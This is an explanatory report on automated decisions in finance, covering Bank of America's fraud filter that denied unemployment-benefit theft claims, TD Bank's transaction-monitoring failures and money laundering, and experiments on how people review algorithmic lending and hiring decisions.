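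The claim about testing has the broadest implications. Earnest had mentioned its underwriting technology in its advertisements, and the state argued that customers could reasonably expect the company to have adequate safeguards against unlawful lending. On this theory, a lender can break the law by failing to check its model, even if nobody proves that the model harmed a particular group, and a lender that never tried to measure a disparity could not defend itself by saying it didn't know about it.

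State action can also protect people in other states. The ban on the two college variables applies to all of Earnest's current and future models, not only those it uses for Massachusetts residents. But the settlement binds only Earnest, and another lender could still ask a court to reject the state's legal theory.

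## Bank of America's automated fraud filter

Unlike Earnest's applicants, Bank of America's customers could see at once that something was wrong, because money had disappeared from their accounts. When they reported the theft, the bank's software rejected many of the reports without an investigation.

The bank ran prepaid debit cards that 12 states used to pay unemployment benefits. The states decided who was eligible and sent the money, while the bank loaded it onto the cards and handled reports of theft. California did not pay for this service, according to American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*, and the bank earned transaction fees and other income from the cards. California's cards had only a magnetic stripe, which thieves can copy more easily than a chip. The bank had been putting chips in its ordinary debit cards since 2014.

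Unemployment reached 14.7% in April 2020, and thieves and impostors targeted unemployment benefits. On 14 July 2022, the CFPB and the OCC (2022) issued separate orders over Bank of America's response to the fraud. The bank accepted the CFPB's order without admitting or denying its findings.

### Three flags in place of an investigation

Until late September 2020, staff investigating a disputed withdrawal could compare its location with the customer's home and habits, look at footage from the cash machine or contact the customer. From 28 September, after claims had surged over the summer, the bank ran every claim through a program that checked for three flags. If the program found any of them, the bank denied the claim and froze the account. The program used fixed rules rather than a learned model, and the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million* calls the rules "a simple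 set of flags".

Public documents describe only one of the three flags. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs’ Motion for Class Certification* (2025), it covered transactions made with a PIN that the customer said someone else had obtained. In practice, it applied to every claim about a cash machine withdrawal. Thieves who have copied a card and recorded its PIN usually use a cash machine, so honest victims' reports triggered the flag just as false ones did.

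Lindsay McClure was in El Cajon when she got a text message about a withdrawal of $1,003 in Los Angeles, 127 miles away. She filed a claim on 1 December 2020, and the bank's representative told her a thorough investigation would take 30 to 45 business days. The bank's letter closing the claim was dated the next day. Like every other such denial, it used a template saying that the account or the claim had been "the subject of fraud or suspicious activity".

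The bank also ran the filter on old claims. In California it reversed more than 11,000 refunds that it had already investigated and paid. Kuang Ting Chong received a letter in early September confirming that his $1,000 refund was permanent. A month later the bank took the money back, which overdrew his account, and his next benefit payments went towards the debt.

For about two months from 4 October, a fault in the filter stopped it from freezing the accounts it flagged. When the bank discovered this, it froze most of them at once, around 17 December. McClure therefore lost her benefits more than two weeks after she reported the theft. The bank refunded the $1,003 in late January, the day after she sued, but kept the account frozen for another two weeks.

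### What counts as a reasonable investigation

Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a bank can reject a claim of unauthorised use only if it has investigated in good faith and has a reasonable basis for its conclusion. It must at least review its own records. It has ten business days to report the result, or up to 45 days for a cash machine withdrawal if it first provisionally credits the customer with the disputed amount. The bank bears the burden of proving that the customer authorised the payment.

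The filter in effect moved that burden to the customer, who had to ask for reconsideration and send in evidence. The CFPB found that the bank had used the filter alone to deny about 188,000 claims from customers whom it had wrongly refused. (The order let the bank withhold redress from anyone a state later disqualified, so a few of these people may not have been entitled to benefits.)

The bank had reason to expect such mistakes. An internal presentation from September 2020 said that establishing fraud would require a detailed review of each account, "which given the volume, is unmanageable".

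### Why the phone lines failed

Customers in California could report a theft only by telephone, not at a branch or on the bank's website. They had to call the main call centre, which transferred them to a separate claims unit, the only one allowed to accept a report. Until the end of September 2020 that unit had fewer than 300 agents for the whole country, and it closed on Sundays. The average wait was nearly two hours in May and June 2020 and more than an hour that autumn. Azuri Moon spent about eleven hours on the phone over four days to report the loss of $1,800.

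Getting an account unfrozen was even harder. Until March 2021 the bank generally sent Californians to the state's Employment Development Department to prove their identity. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff for 6.7 million calls a week, and in August it resolved 1% of calls. Bank managers had met department officials dozens of times that summer but did not tell them about the filter before using it. Some of the bank's call centre agents wrongly told customers that the state had ordered the freeze.

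This is an accountability gap because the bank referred people affected by its decision to an agency that had not made it and could not answer the phone. The only exception was for hardship complaints that reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer or legal aid group, or the media. Diane Davis, who lost $7,000, got a refund after ABC7 News contacted the bank about her case.

A frozen account also could not receive new benefit payments. Customers went weeks or months without income, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of a car. On 18 March 2021 the bank began blocking cards instead of freezing accounts. A block still stopped all spending, but customers could lift it by proving their identity to the bank. The bank kept using the filter to deny claims until 8 June.

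### How many honest customers a filter catches

Even a much better filter than this one can flag more honest people than criminals if fraud is rare. Suppose 2% of a bank's 100,000 accounts are fraudulent, and its filter catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It then flags 1,800 fraudsters (90% of 2,000) and 4,900 honest customers (5% of 98,000). If the bank freezes every flagged account, 73% of the frozen accounts belong to honest people.

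With p for the fraud rate, d for the share of fraudsters caught and f for the share of honest customers wrongly flagged, the honest share of frozen accounts is

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp]

The table keeps d at 90% and f at 5% and changes only the fraud rate.

| Fraud rate | Fraudsters flagged | Honest customers flagged | Honest share of frozen accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 450 | 4,975 | 92% |
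| 2% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 73% |
| 5.3% | 4,770 | 4,735 | 50% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 33% |
| 30% | 27,000 | 3,500 | 11% |

The number of criminals caught changes between the first row and the fourth, but the number of honest people caught hardly does. A filter that looks acceptable during a wave of fraud can therefore be wrong about most of the people it catches once the wave has passed, even if the software hasn't changed.

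The flag for cash machine withdrawals caught every such claim, honest or not, so d and f were both 100% and the formula reduces to 1 − p. The honest share of the flagged claims therefore equals the honest share of all cash machine claims, and the flag did not help the bank tell which of those customers were lying. Bank of America could fairly object that it ran its filter on claims, not on all accounts, and that false claims were far more common than 2% in 2020. That is probably true, but even if 30% of the claims were false, 70% of the people it flagged were honest.

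The bank's reversals give some idea of its error rate. In June 2021 ABC7 News reported that the bank had received about 250,000 fraud claims on the California cards and rejected 150,000. About 27,000 customers appealed, and about 15,000 of them (56%) got refunds. People with honest claims were presumably more likely to appeal, so that rate may not hold for the rest. The bank wrongly rejected about 15,000 claims (10%) if nobody else had an honest claim, and about 83,000 if the 56% rate held for all rejections. The CFPB's later count of 188,000 claims across the 12 states suggests the true number was closer to the higher figure.

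The bank could have learned much of this before it froze anything. Its investigators had already examined and approved thousands of claims, and the filter flagged more than 11,000 of them. Some of those may have been frauds that the investigators missed. Re-examining a few hundred would have shown roughly how many, but the bank assumed the filter was right and reversed the refunds.

### The bank's defence

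Bank of America called the benefits fraud "perhaps the largest epidemic of consumer financial fraud in U.S. history", and one of its managers cited an estimate that criminals had obtained over $32 billion in California benefits. Many impostors drew benefits in other people's names, spent the money, then reported their own spending as theft so that the bank would pay them again.

Delay was also expensive, because a bank with a backlog must give provisional credit after ten business days, and a criminal can withdraw it and disappear before the investigation ends. The bank raised this point when customers asked a court to make it reopen their claims. It seems the strongest part of the bank's case, because the deadline is the same for impostors and real victims, and the bank had no quick way to tell them apart. But while the bank lost money when it paid a false claim, it saved money at the customer's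 expense when the filter wrongly rejected an honest one.

A spokesperson for the bank also said that the states had hired it and were themselves responsible too, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Fines Bank of America $100M Over Alleged Unlawful Account Freezing*. The states did decide who was eligible, and many of the impostors got through at that stage. But the bank did not tell California about the filter in advance, so it is hard to attribute the filter to pressure from that state.

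According to Law360's *In re Bank of America California Unemployment Benefits Litigation*, the bank complained in court that its customers had first accused it of doing too little about fraud and then of doing too much. The two accusations are compatible, because chips would have made the cards harder to copy, whereas the filter did nothing to stop thieves who had already withdrawn the cash. The bank replied that its contract with the state required only magnetic-stripe cards.

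### Penalties, refunds and a trial still to come

The CFPB imposed a $100 million penalty and the OCC another $125 million. The bank also had to refund the stolen amounts, pay each customer a lump sum for the time they couldn't access their account, and let an independent administrator award more to anyone who could prove a larger loss. The CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A.* (2022) puts the harm at hundreds of millions of dollars. The review of claims was still going on in October 2024, four years after the bank introduced the filter.

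Customers had obtained a court order a year before the regulators acted. In May 2021, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found a "strong likelihood" that the bank was breaking the law on investigations (*Order re Preliminary Injunction*, 2021). The June injunction barred the bank from using the filter's results on California claims and required it to reopen claims it had denied based only on those results.

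In June 2025, a federal court in San Diego let the customers' claims for damages proceed as class actions. The bank argued that it had already repaid everyone in full and that the classes still included criminals. On 18 August 2026, Judge Gonzalo Curiel rejected most of its arguments and sent the case to trial on behalf of more than 100,000 Californians, according to Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026). They can seek triple damages, and punitive damages if they prove that the bank acted with malice or oppression. Curiel had earlier required the chief executive to give evidence under oath, which neither regulator's order did. A similar case over Nevada's cards is also going ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *BofA Stuck With Suit Over Nevada Prepaid Benefits-Card Program* (2026).

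### A lawful division of work

The CFPB's order forbids the bank to deny a claim or freeze a benefit account "solely" because of a fraud filter, and requires it to consider all the relevant information it holds. The order does not ban filters, so the bank can still use one to choose which claims an investigator sees first.

This would work well with the invented filter above. Investigators would examine 6,700 flagged accounts instead of 100,000. At three hours each, that is about 20,000 hours, or a year's work for 12 or 13 people. If they cleared 95% of the honest customers, 245 would still have frozen accounts instead of 4,900.

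Bank of America's flag would have saved its investigators much less work, because it selected every cash machine claim and someone would have had to look at nearly all of them. Reviewing the 188,000 claims the CFPB counted, at three hours each and an assumed $50 an hour, would have cost $28 million, an eighth of the penalties. An equal number of false claims would have doubled that. At those costs, money was probably not the main obstacle, but finding investigators may have been. The bank would have needed about 520 of them for the 36 weeks the filter ran, or twice as many with the false claims, and skilled staff were scarce (TD Bank was short of them for its money-laundering monitoring).

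Software could have sped up investigations by gathering the records an investigator needs. The bank knew where each customer lived and usually withdrew cash. J. Michael Willrich's claim included withdrawals in Washington State, more than 1,200 miles from his home in San Diego, and 21 purchases at a store there. A program that showed those facts on one screen would have let an investigator see within minutes that the claim was plausible, though not proven, since a customer can lend a card to an accomplice.

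Identity checks could have dealt with many of the impostors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction* (2021) let customers unblock a card by showing identification at a branch, and required the bank to answer calls within five minutes on average, 90% of the time. The bank helped write these terms and had 20 days to meet the call target, which suggests that the terms were feasible by mid-2021, though they might not have been during the surge of the previous summer. An identity check can't show whether a genuine cardholder is lying about a withdrawal, so the bank would still need an investigator to decide the claim, ideally one who looked at the location records and camera footage before seeing the flag.

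## TD Bank's transaction monitoring and the shortage of skilled staff

After its settlement, Bank of America could still use software to choose which fraud claims its investigators examined first. Banks look for money laundering in much the same way, using software to flag unusual payments for people to investigate. At TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, the software skipped most payments, and for years the investigators could not keep up with the ones it flagged.

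In October 2024 TD became the first US bank to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering, according to Attorney General Merrick Garland in ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty*. The bank admitted the facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*. It neither admitted nor denied the additional findings in the *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that receives banks' reports of suspicious activity. TD's monitoring system applied fixed rules rather than models learned from data.

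### From payment to report

A monitoring system checks payments against rules called scenarios. Each scenario describes a pattern that criminals often produce, such as large cash deposits followed by quick transfers abroad, and sets thresholds for the amount and time period. If an account crosses them, the system generates an alert. An analyst then reads the account's history and decides whether the activity has an innocent explanation. If it doesn't, the bank must send FinCEN a suspicious activity report, generally within 30 days of detecting the facts behind it. The bank must also report every cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not it looks suspicious.

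The thresholds determine how many analysts a bank needs. If the scenarios generate 10,000 alerts a month and one analyst can clear 160, the bank needs 63 analysts. With only 51, it clears 8,160 alerts a month, and the backlog grows by 1,840 a month, to about 66,000 after three years. The bank can hire 12 more analysts or raise the thresholds until only 8,160 alerts arrive each month. Raising the thresholds is much cheaper, and the crimes that no longer trigger an alert go unnoticed.

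A bank can find out whether a threshold is too high by investigating a sample of activity just below it. If 10 of 200 such cases warrant a report, the bank should probably lower the threshold. This test takes analysts' time and tends to create more work for them afterwards.

### Scenarios that hardly changed

TD added no new monitoring scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022 and made no substantive changes to the thresholds of existing ones, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Over the same period it removed at least nine. (FinCEN dates the last additions slightly later, reporting a dozen new scenarios between 2013 and 2015.) None of TD's scenarios detected a change in a customer's usual behaviour, which is a standard warning sign. The bank also applied the same thresholds to a one-person business as to a Fortune 500 company.

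By early 2018 TD had effectively stopped testing the thresholds in its transaction monitoring. Over the next five years it tested one of its roughly 40 US monitoring scenarios. In February 2018 another American bank settled with the Justice Department, partly because it had stopped this kind of testing, and a TD compliance executive assured a committee that TD did a lot of it.

Several of the gaps began as temporary measures. In 2011 the bank switched off scenarios for large cash transactions by businesses, intending to recalibrate them, and left them off until late 2022. In late 2016 it began a software upgrade and paused all changes to scenarios until the work was finished. The upgrade was due by October 2017 but took until December 2019. By then TD was considering a different vendor, and it paused changes again during that transition. It did not start using the new system until August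 2024. The pauses for these two projects helped to prevent improvements to the monitoring for most of eight years.

Managers also judged proposed changes by how many alerts they would cause. Senior managers approved updates to the list of high-risk countries only if the number of alerts would stay the same or fall, so staff could remove countries but not add any.

### Payments outside the system

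Between 1 January 2018 and 12 April 2024, TD did not monitor 92% of its transactions, or 74% by value. That was more than 14.6 billion transactions worth over $18.3 trillion. These totals work out to an average of about $1,250 per unmonitored transaction, compared with about $5,000 per monitored one, but the U.S. Department of Justice describes the unmonitored transactions as a mix of lower and higher risks.

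The largest excluded categories were domestic payments through the automated clearing house (ACH), the network that carries American wages and bills, and most checks. TD's system lacked the transaction codes needed to monitor 98% of domestic ACH payments. A missing code had also kept Commonwealth Bank's cash deposits out of its reports, but nobody there knew about it. TD staff proposed a monitoring scenario for ACH payments in 2012, and a senior manager rejected it. An internal assessment in 2017 recorded that the bank was not monitoring these payments. Later assessments wrongly stated that it was, because the system monitored a small number of international ACH payments and the assessors had not tested which payments it covered.

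The flaw in TD's monitoring of Zelle, a service for sending money from a phone, was less obvious. The bank began offering Zelle in April 2017 and in 2020 added it to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. Those scenarios generated an alert only if a personal account received about $10,000 or sent about $9,000 within five business days. But TD limited personal customers to $10,000 of Zelle payments in any 30 days. A customer could stay within that limit by sending $2,000 every Monday, and move $104,000 in a year without triggering either scenario. The bank expected these scenarios to produce fewer than ten alerts a month, while its customers sent and received more than $75 billion through Zelle between 2017 and 2023.

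### A flat budget and 70,000 waiting alerts

TD's executives expected every department to keep its budget the same from year to year, which the bank called a "flat cost paradigm". TD spent less on its US anti-money-laundering work in the 2021 financial year than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. FinCEN found that TD knowingly spent "an order of magnitude less than its peers".

In 2016 the head of the investigations unit told senior managers that the unit was more than a dozen full-time employees short, but recommended waiting before hiring. By 2018 the unit had a backlog of over 70,000 alerts, and it left thousands of them uninvestigated for almost a year. During the backlogs TD was late in filing more than 6,000 suspicious activity reports, covering over $500 million. When a senior executive questioned in 2019 whether the programme had enough resources, the head of anti-money-laundering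 proposed, among other things, making reviews less rigorous.

The unit cleared the backlog in 2020 with new staff, overtime, contractors and changes to its procedures. Employees complained that the contractors' work was "sub-par, shoddy, and incompetent". Faster investigations then created a second backlog of accounts that the bank had decided to close. For much of the period, one employee handled thousands of requests a year to close retail accounts. Between 2018 and 2021, customers whose accounts were waiting to be closed made another $5.16 billion in transactions.

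Some managers lacked experience as well. At times, the heads of the investigations unit and of anti-money-laundering operations had never worked in the field before.

### Three laundering networks

The U.S. Department of Justice describes three networks that together laundered more than $600 million through TD. Da Ying Sze ran the largest, which moved about $474 million between 2018 and early 2021. Sze deposited cash at branches into accounts belonging to other people or shell companies. In July 2020 a camera recorded Sze making a $372,000 cash transaction at a Manhattan branch while the account holder sat in the background. TD's report form filled in the account holder's details automatically, and employees seldom added Sze's. As a result, 564 of the bank's cash reports left out the person who had brought the money.

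A second network, which claimed to trade in gold, diamonds and jewellery, moved about $123 million from 2021 to 2023. It deposited most of this as cash in one account, and the system generated no alerts on it. One scenario that TD had switched off in 2011 would have generated about 161 alerts on that account in 13 months, and another 271 on accounts that Sze's network controlled. At the rate assumed above, one analyst could have read all 432 in less than three months. The scenario would also have flagged lawful businesses that handle a lot of cash, so reviewing all its alerts would have taken longer.

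The third network used TD debit cards to withdraw $39 million from cash machines in Colombia. The bank's analysts noticed this method in April 2019. They recommended training branch staff, looking for employees who might be involved, and reconsidering the rules on opening accounts. TD adopted none of these recommendations in the next 18 months, partly because managers worried about the effect on the "customer experience". Withdrawals in Colombia from TD accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021.

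### Who knew and who could act

Many people at TD knew about part of the problem, but those who understood it best had the least power to correct it.

| Who | What they knew | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Branch staff | Sze was depositing huge sums in other people's accounts | Refer the activity to the investigators |
| Monitoring specialists | ACH payments and checks went unmonitored, and the Zelle scenarios did not suit Zelle | Propose new scenarios |
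| Compliance officer for the US bank | The investigators did not normally monitor checks; Sze's companies stood out in regular reports | Raise the gap with the board; order an investigation |
| Chief anti-money-laundering officer | The bank had a "historical underspend" on compliance | Set the budget; restart postponed projects |
| Boards | Understaffing was causing backlogs; scenario reviews were overdue | Insist on more staff |

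Branch staff did refer Sze to the investigators, though not every time. In February 2021 a branch employee asked how one day's purchases of bank checks could not be money laundering, and a back-office colleague answered, "oh it 100% is". But the team that handled these referrals was also understaffed. In August 2020 a manager allowed the team to tell branches to stop sending referrals about certain customers, including Sze's network, unless the activity changed or lasted more than 60 days. Several branch employees took this to mean that the bank had accepted the risk.

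US law requires every bank to appoint an officer responsible for day-to-day compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act, the main law against money laundering. TD therefore had a named person to hold accountable, while Commonwealth Bank had no such person for its missing reports. But the head of TD's monitoring technology reported to the chief anti-money-laundering officer at its Canadian parent, and the US officer believed technology was somebody else's responsibility. The US officer also received regular reports showing the unusually large cash purchases by Sze's companies, but did not read them carefully and wrongly assumed that other executives were receiving them. FinCEN found that the officer's only comment on one of these reports was a request to produce it less often.

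The boards knew less than the officers but enough to ask questions. FinCEN found no evidence that anyone told the boards about the missing scenarios until late in the period. But they knew that inadequate staffing was a root cause of the backlogs, and had heard for years that the work would soon be back on schedule.

### Penalties and prosecutions

The Justice Department fined TD Bank $1.43 billion and required it to forfeit $452 million. FinCEN's penalty was $1.3 billion, the OCC's was $450 million (OCC, *Fact Sheet*, 2024), and the Federal Reserve's was $123.5 million. The agencies credited some of these payments against others, so the bank owed about $3.1 billion. TD also agreed to five years' probation and to independent monitors for three years under the plea and four under FinCEN's order (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The OCC also capped the bank's assets, which limits its growth until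 it has built proper controls (OCC, 2024).

Garland said that "no individual involved in TD Bank's illegal conduct is off limits". In June 2026 Leonardo Ayala, a retail banker, was sentenced to 24 months in prison for taking bribes and helping to launder more than $5.5 million to Colombia (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, *TD Bank Insider Sentenced to Prison for Accepting Bribes*). In July a court sentenced Wilfredo Aquino, an assistant branch manager, to 46 months. Aquino had processed about 1,680 bank checks worth more than $92 million for Sze's network and accepted gift cards worth over $11,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, *Two TD Bank Insiders Sentenced for Facilitating Money Laundering, Fraud*). In October, Appel (2026) reported in *Former Florida TD Bank employee admits laundering millions for Colombian criminals* that another branch employee, in Florida,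 had pleaded guilty to laundering about $4.8 million.

These defendants worked in branches and had taken gifts or bribes, so their cases do not settle whether a manager should be held responsible for leaving a monitoring system without money or staff. TD removed its US compliance officer from that post in May 2023. FinCEN also required an independent review, the first it had imposed of this kind, to identify employees who were involved in the misconduct or failed to report it to their superiors.

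The repairs were still under way in December 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026). TD had earlier said that it expected to reach "important milestones" in 2026 and 2027 (American Banker's *Ex-TD employee pleads guilty to helping move $26M to Colombia*). Other firms have had similar trouble. In October 2026 US regulators fined American Express $350 million over alleged failures to detect and report $13 billion of potentially illicit activity over roughly a decade (Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses*).

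### Whether firms can check their AI

Anyone at TD with access to the Zelle monitoring scenario could have compared its thresholds with the payment limit. A machine-learning model has no explicit thresholds of this kind, so the people who check it need more training. They also need to be able to tell a manager who depends on the model that it is wrong.

The broadest recent survey of how banks do this is a commercially sponsored study by the research company FT Longitude with the software companies SAS and Microsoft. It covered 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 18% said they had fully operational AI governance, while 76% expected AI to make credit and risk decisions autonomously and at scale by 2031. It also reports that 26% had no dedicated policy on the risks of AI models, and 42% had no defined way to switch off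 a model that went outside its limits. At 92% of the banks, at least one large language model had been developed or was running outside the formal rules.

Both sponsors sell products to banks, and SAS has a division for risk, fraud and compliance software, so they benefit if banks conclude that their own controls are weak. The study also counts some practices as weaknesses that may not be weaknesses. Only 36% of the banks continuously retrained or updated their models, but a lender may keep a model unchanged on purpose so that it knows how often the model makes mistakes. TD also used SAS software. In a 2021 chat message, a TD manager wrote that the bank had added no new scenario "since we first implemented SAS", and blamed problems with the installation.

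These figures cover procedures rather than staff skill, and a bank can have a policy and a switch but no employee who would recognise when to use the switch. The Bank of England and FCA survey comes closer to measuring skill, but it relied on firms' own ratings of how well they understood their AI. An older review by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates financial firms' conduct, also concentrated on policies. *Beware the gap* (2024) examined 23 firms and found that nearly half had no policy that considered fairness or bias towards consumers.

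Even good validators can help only if somebody acts on their findings. In 2015 validators found that TD's method of adjusting its monitoring thresholds was statistically inadequate, and the bank adopted a better one. In 2017 validators advised TD to look for crimes it was missing as well as for false positives. The bank eventually set up a process for reviewing its scenarios, but half of the reviews were still outstanding in 2020.

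Supervisors need the same skills. In July 2021 TD truthfully told the OCC that it monitored Zelle payments with scenarios, but did not give their thresholds. An examiner who knew that the thresholds mattered could have asked for them and found the fault in minutes. The OCC also lacked persistence. It told TD in 2015 to monitor high-risk customers more closely, and heard in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that new scenarios were in development, but TD never introduced them.

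### Why the shortage lasts

TD's experience suggests that some of the shortage results from a decision not to pay for staff. Once regulators were investigating, the bank nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering workforce in the six months to May 2024. It could evidently find people when it chose to hire, though the increase is little evidence of how skilled they were.

Managers had personal reasons to keep the team small. In their annual self-assessments, both the chief anti-money-laundering officer and the US compliance officer listed keeping to a flat budget as an accomplishment. A bank pays its analysts every month, but a missed crime usually costs it nothing unless the authorities find out.

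People who understand both money laundering and a particular vendor's software are probably harder to find than analysts. TD began in 2008 with its vendor's standard scenarios and did not consider whether they suited its products. In 2020 an employee wrote that the bank could not code a scenario properly and that hiring a coder would cost too much. Some expertise in a vendor's software loses its value when a bank changes vendors, as TD did, so both the bank and its staff have less reason to develop it.

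Automating junior work could make the shortage worse. Analysts who read hundreds of alerts learn what ordinary business looks like, and some notice what the system misses. In May 2021, a TD analyst investigating possible human trafficking that a colleague had reported manually found that many of the accounts used Zelle and similar services, and that the monitoring system had raised no alert. A bank that lets software close routine alerts saves on salaries now, but in ten years it may have fewer experienced analysts to promote unless it trains junior staff in some other way.

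### Whether AI can do the checking

Current AI models can read an alert and the customer's file and draft a report for far less than an analyst's wage. Cheap review would have removed TD's main reason for keeping the number of alerts down. It might also have led the bank to review 1.6 million customers it had never rated for risk. A small sample suggested in 2019 that more than 200,000 of them could be high-risk, but a committee decided against the review, partly because the work would compete with other projects.

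TD's records give some evidence of what better software can find. In 2024, a new scenario that detects changes in behaviour led the bank to report a customer whose transactions had shown signs of terrorist financing for four years. In 2023, TD tested its replacement system and found that the new system would monitor roughly $1 trillion more in wire transfers over five and a half months than the old one. It also found that it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff to handle the alerts. Because better detection creates more work for reviewers, the total number of staff needed would fall only if AI did much of the reviewing.

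An AI reviewer that learns from analysts' past decisions may also learn their mistakes. FinCEN describes a group of supposed precious-metals companies, apparently the second network above. TD's investigators closed alerts on these companies' payments if the other party's name contained a word such as "jewels", assuming that two jewellers were doing business. Suppose analysts wrongly close 100 suspicious alerts, 60 of them because of this habit. A second reviewer that misses 10% of cases, independently of the analysts, would leave 10 undetected. A reviewer trained on the analysts' decisions might repeat all 60 of those mistakes and miss 10% of the other 40, leaving 64 undetected.

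A bank could look for such mistakes by having experienced investigators reopen a random sample of closed alerts. If AI closed 60,000 alerts a month and investigators found no errors in 300 of them, the bank could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, by the same calculation as for Wells Fargo's refusals. That would still allow for up to 600 wrongly closed alerts a month. At three hours per alert, the sample would take 900 hours, or about a month's work for six people. Reviewing every alert would take far more people, but all six would need to be skilled enough to recognise laundering that the AI had missed.

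TD's largest gap was in ACH payments, which never produced alerts, so sampling closed alerts would not have revealed it. In the FT Longitude study, 19% of banks monitored their models in real time for drift, meaning changes in a model's data or performance. Such monitoring would also have missed the gap, because a payment type that has never reached the model cannot show up as a change. Software could find the gap by comparing the payment types in the bank's ledger with those in the monitoring system, but someone who knows the bank's products would have to set up the comparison and judge which omissions were safe.

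Someone would also need the authority to act on the result. Between August 2023 and February 2024, TD executives received at least four presentations showing how much more the new system covered than the old one. They did not introduce temporary controls or tell the regulators, and the bank began to deal with the gap only after a regulator learned of it.

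## Experiments on people who review automated decisions

TD Bank needed more skilled people to check its alerts, but adding a reviewer does not always reduce mistakes, because a reviewer can overturn correct decisions as well as wrong ones. Researchers have tested how well people review automated decisions, mostly with machine-learning models that score or grade applicants.

### How a reviewer can add errors

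Suppose a system makes 10,000 lending decisions and gets 10% of them wrong. A reviewer checks them all, corrects 30% of the wrong decisions and wrongly changes 5% of the right ones. The review removes 300 of the 1,000 errors but adds 450 new ones (5% of 9,000), which raises the total to 1,150 and the error rate from 10% to 11.5%.

With e for the system's error rate, c for the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and w for the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer spoils, the final error rate is

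e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

This is lower than e only if c is greater than w(1 − e)/e, which is 45% in the example. That means more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right, but only 300 of the 750 in the example were.

| System's error rate | c needed if w is 5% | c needed if w is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | 2% |
| 20% | 20% | 4% |
| 10% | 45% | 9% |
| 5% | 95% | 19% |
| 1% | Impossible | 99% |

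The more accurate the system, the harder it is for a person to improve on it. If only 1% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer who corrects every error but also overturns 5% of the correct decisions raises the error rate to about 5%. A reviewer who approves everything, the extreme case of automation bias, leaves the error rate at 1%, and the bank loses only the money it spends on the reviewer's salary.

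The formula counts all errors equally, but a bank would not. At Dana Ruiz's bank, a good loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $11,500. If a reviewer stops 30 loans that would have defaulted but also refuses 200 applicants who would have repaid, the number of errors rises by 170 and the bank saves $145,000, but those 200 applicants are harmed.

### Early experiments with the public

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants estimated risk in two settings, loan applications and the release of criminal defendants before trial, with a model's prediction to help them. Green and Chen varied how they presented the prediction and set three standards. People should predict more accurately with the model than without it, be able to judge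 its accuracy and rely on it accordingly, and use it without bias.

Almost every version made people more accurate, but none met the other two standards. Participants could not tell how well they or the model were doing, and they relied on the model no more when it performed well than when it performed badly. This is a serious weakness in a reviewer, who has to tell wrong decisions from right ones in order to correct only the wrong ones. The participants were not loan officers, so the experiment shows a risk but does not establish how bank staff behave.

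Seeing a risk score can also lead people to give risk more weight relative to the other purposes of a decision. Green and Chen (2021) found this effect in a later experiment with 2,140 members of the public, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*.

### Professionals who ignored good advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany. Half worked in banking and chose whom to lend to, and the other half worked in human resources and chose whom to hire.

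The applicants were 528 members of the public. The researchers had lent each of them 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, which then tripled. Each borrower decided how much of the 300 units to give back. For the hiring task, the same people added up numbers for five minutes.

The researchers trained two kinds of model on these results. A "generic" AI used each applicant's gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality.

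Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third the generic one. Those with an AI saw its overall grade, its grade for every characteristic and a statement of whether relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper, reports that professionals chose the applicant the AI favoured only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, even when the AI rated that applicant two grades above the other, the largest possible difference. They followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally, but they mostly ignored both, so the result is not good evidence that people obey a discriminatory machine. The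 paper describes the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

| Average repayment on a loan of 100 units | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants the bankers chose | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Applicants the AI recommended | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |

Without an AI, the bankers did no better than choosing at random, and having one did not help them. If they had followed the generic AI, they would have earned about 10 units more per loan. That advantage is probably overstated, though, because the researchers trained and tested the models on the same 528 people.

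The professionals' choices reflected both the AI's biases and their own. Without an AI, the professionals as a group favoured women and Germans, although the bankers among them showed no clear preference for either. The generic AI shifted choices towards men and Germans. Gaudeul and colleagues write in the conference paper that this turned the bias against men into one against women, but the detailed results in the 2025 report show only a smaller bias against men. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but German professionals still favoured Germans. People's stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

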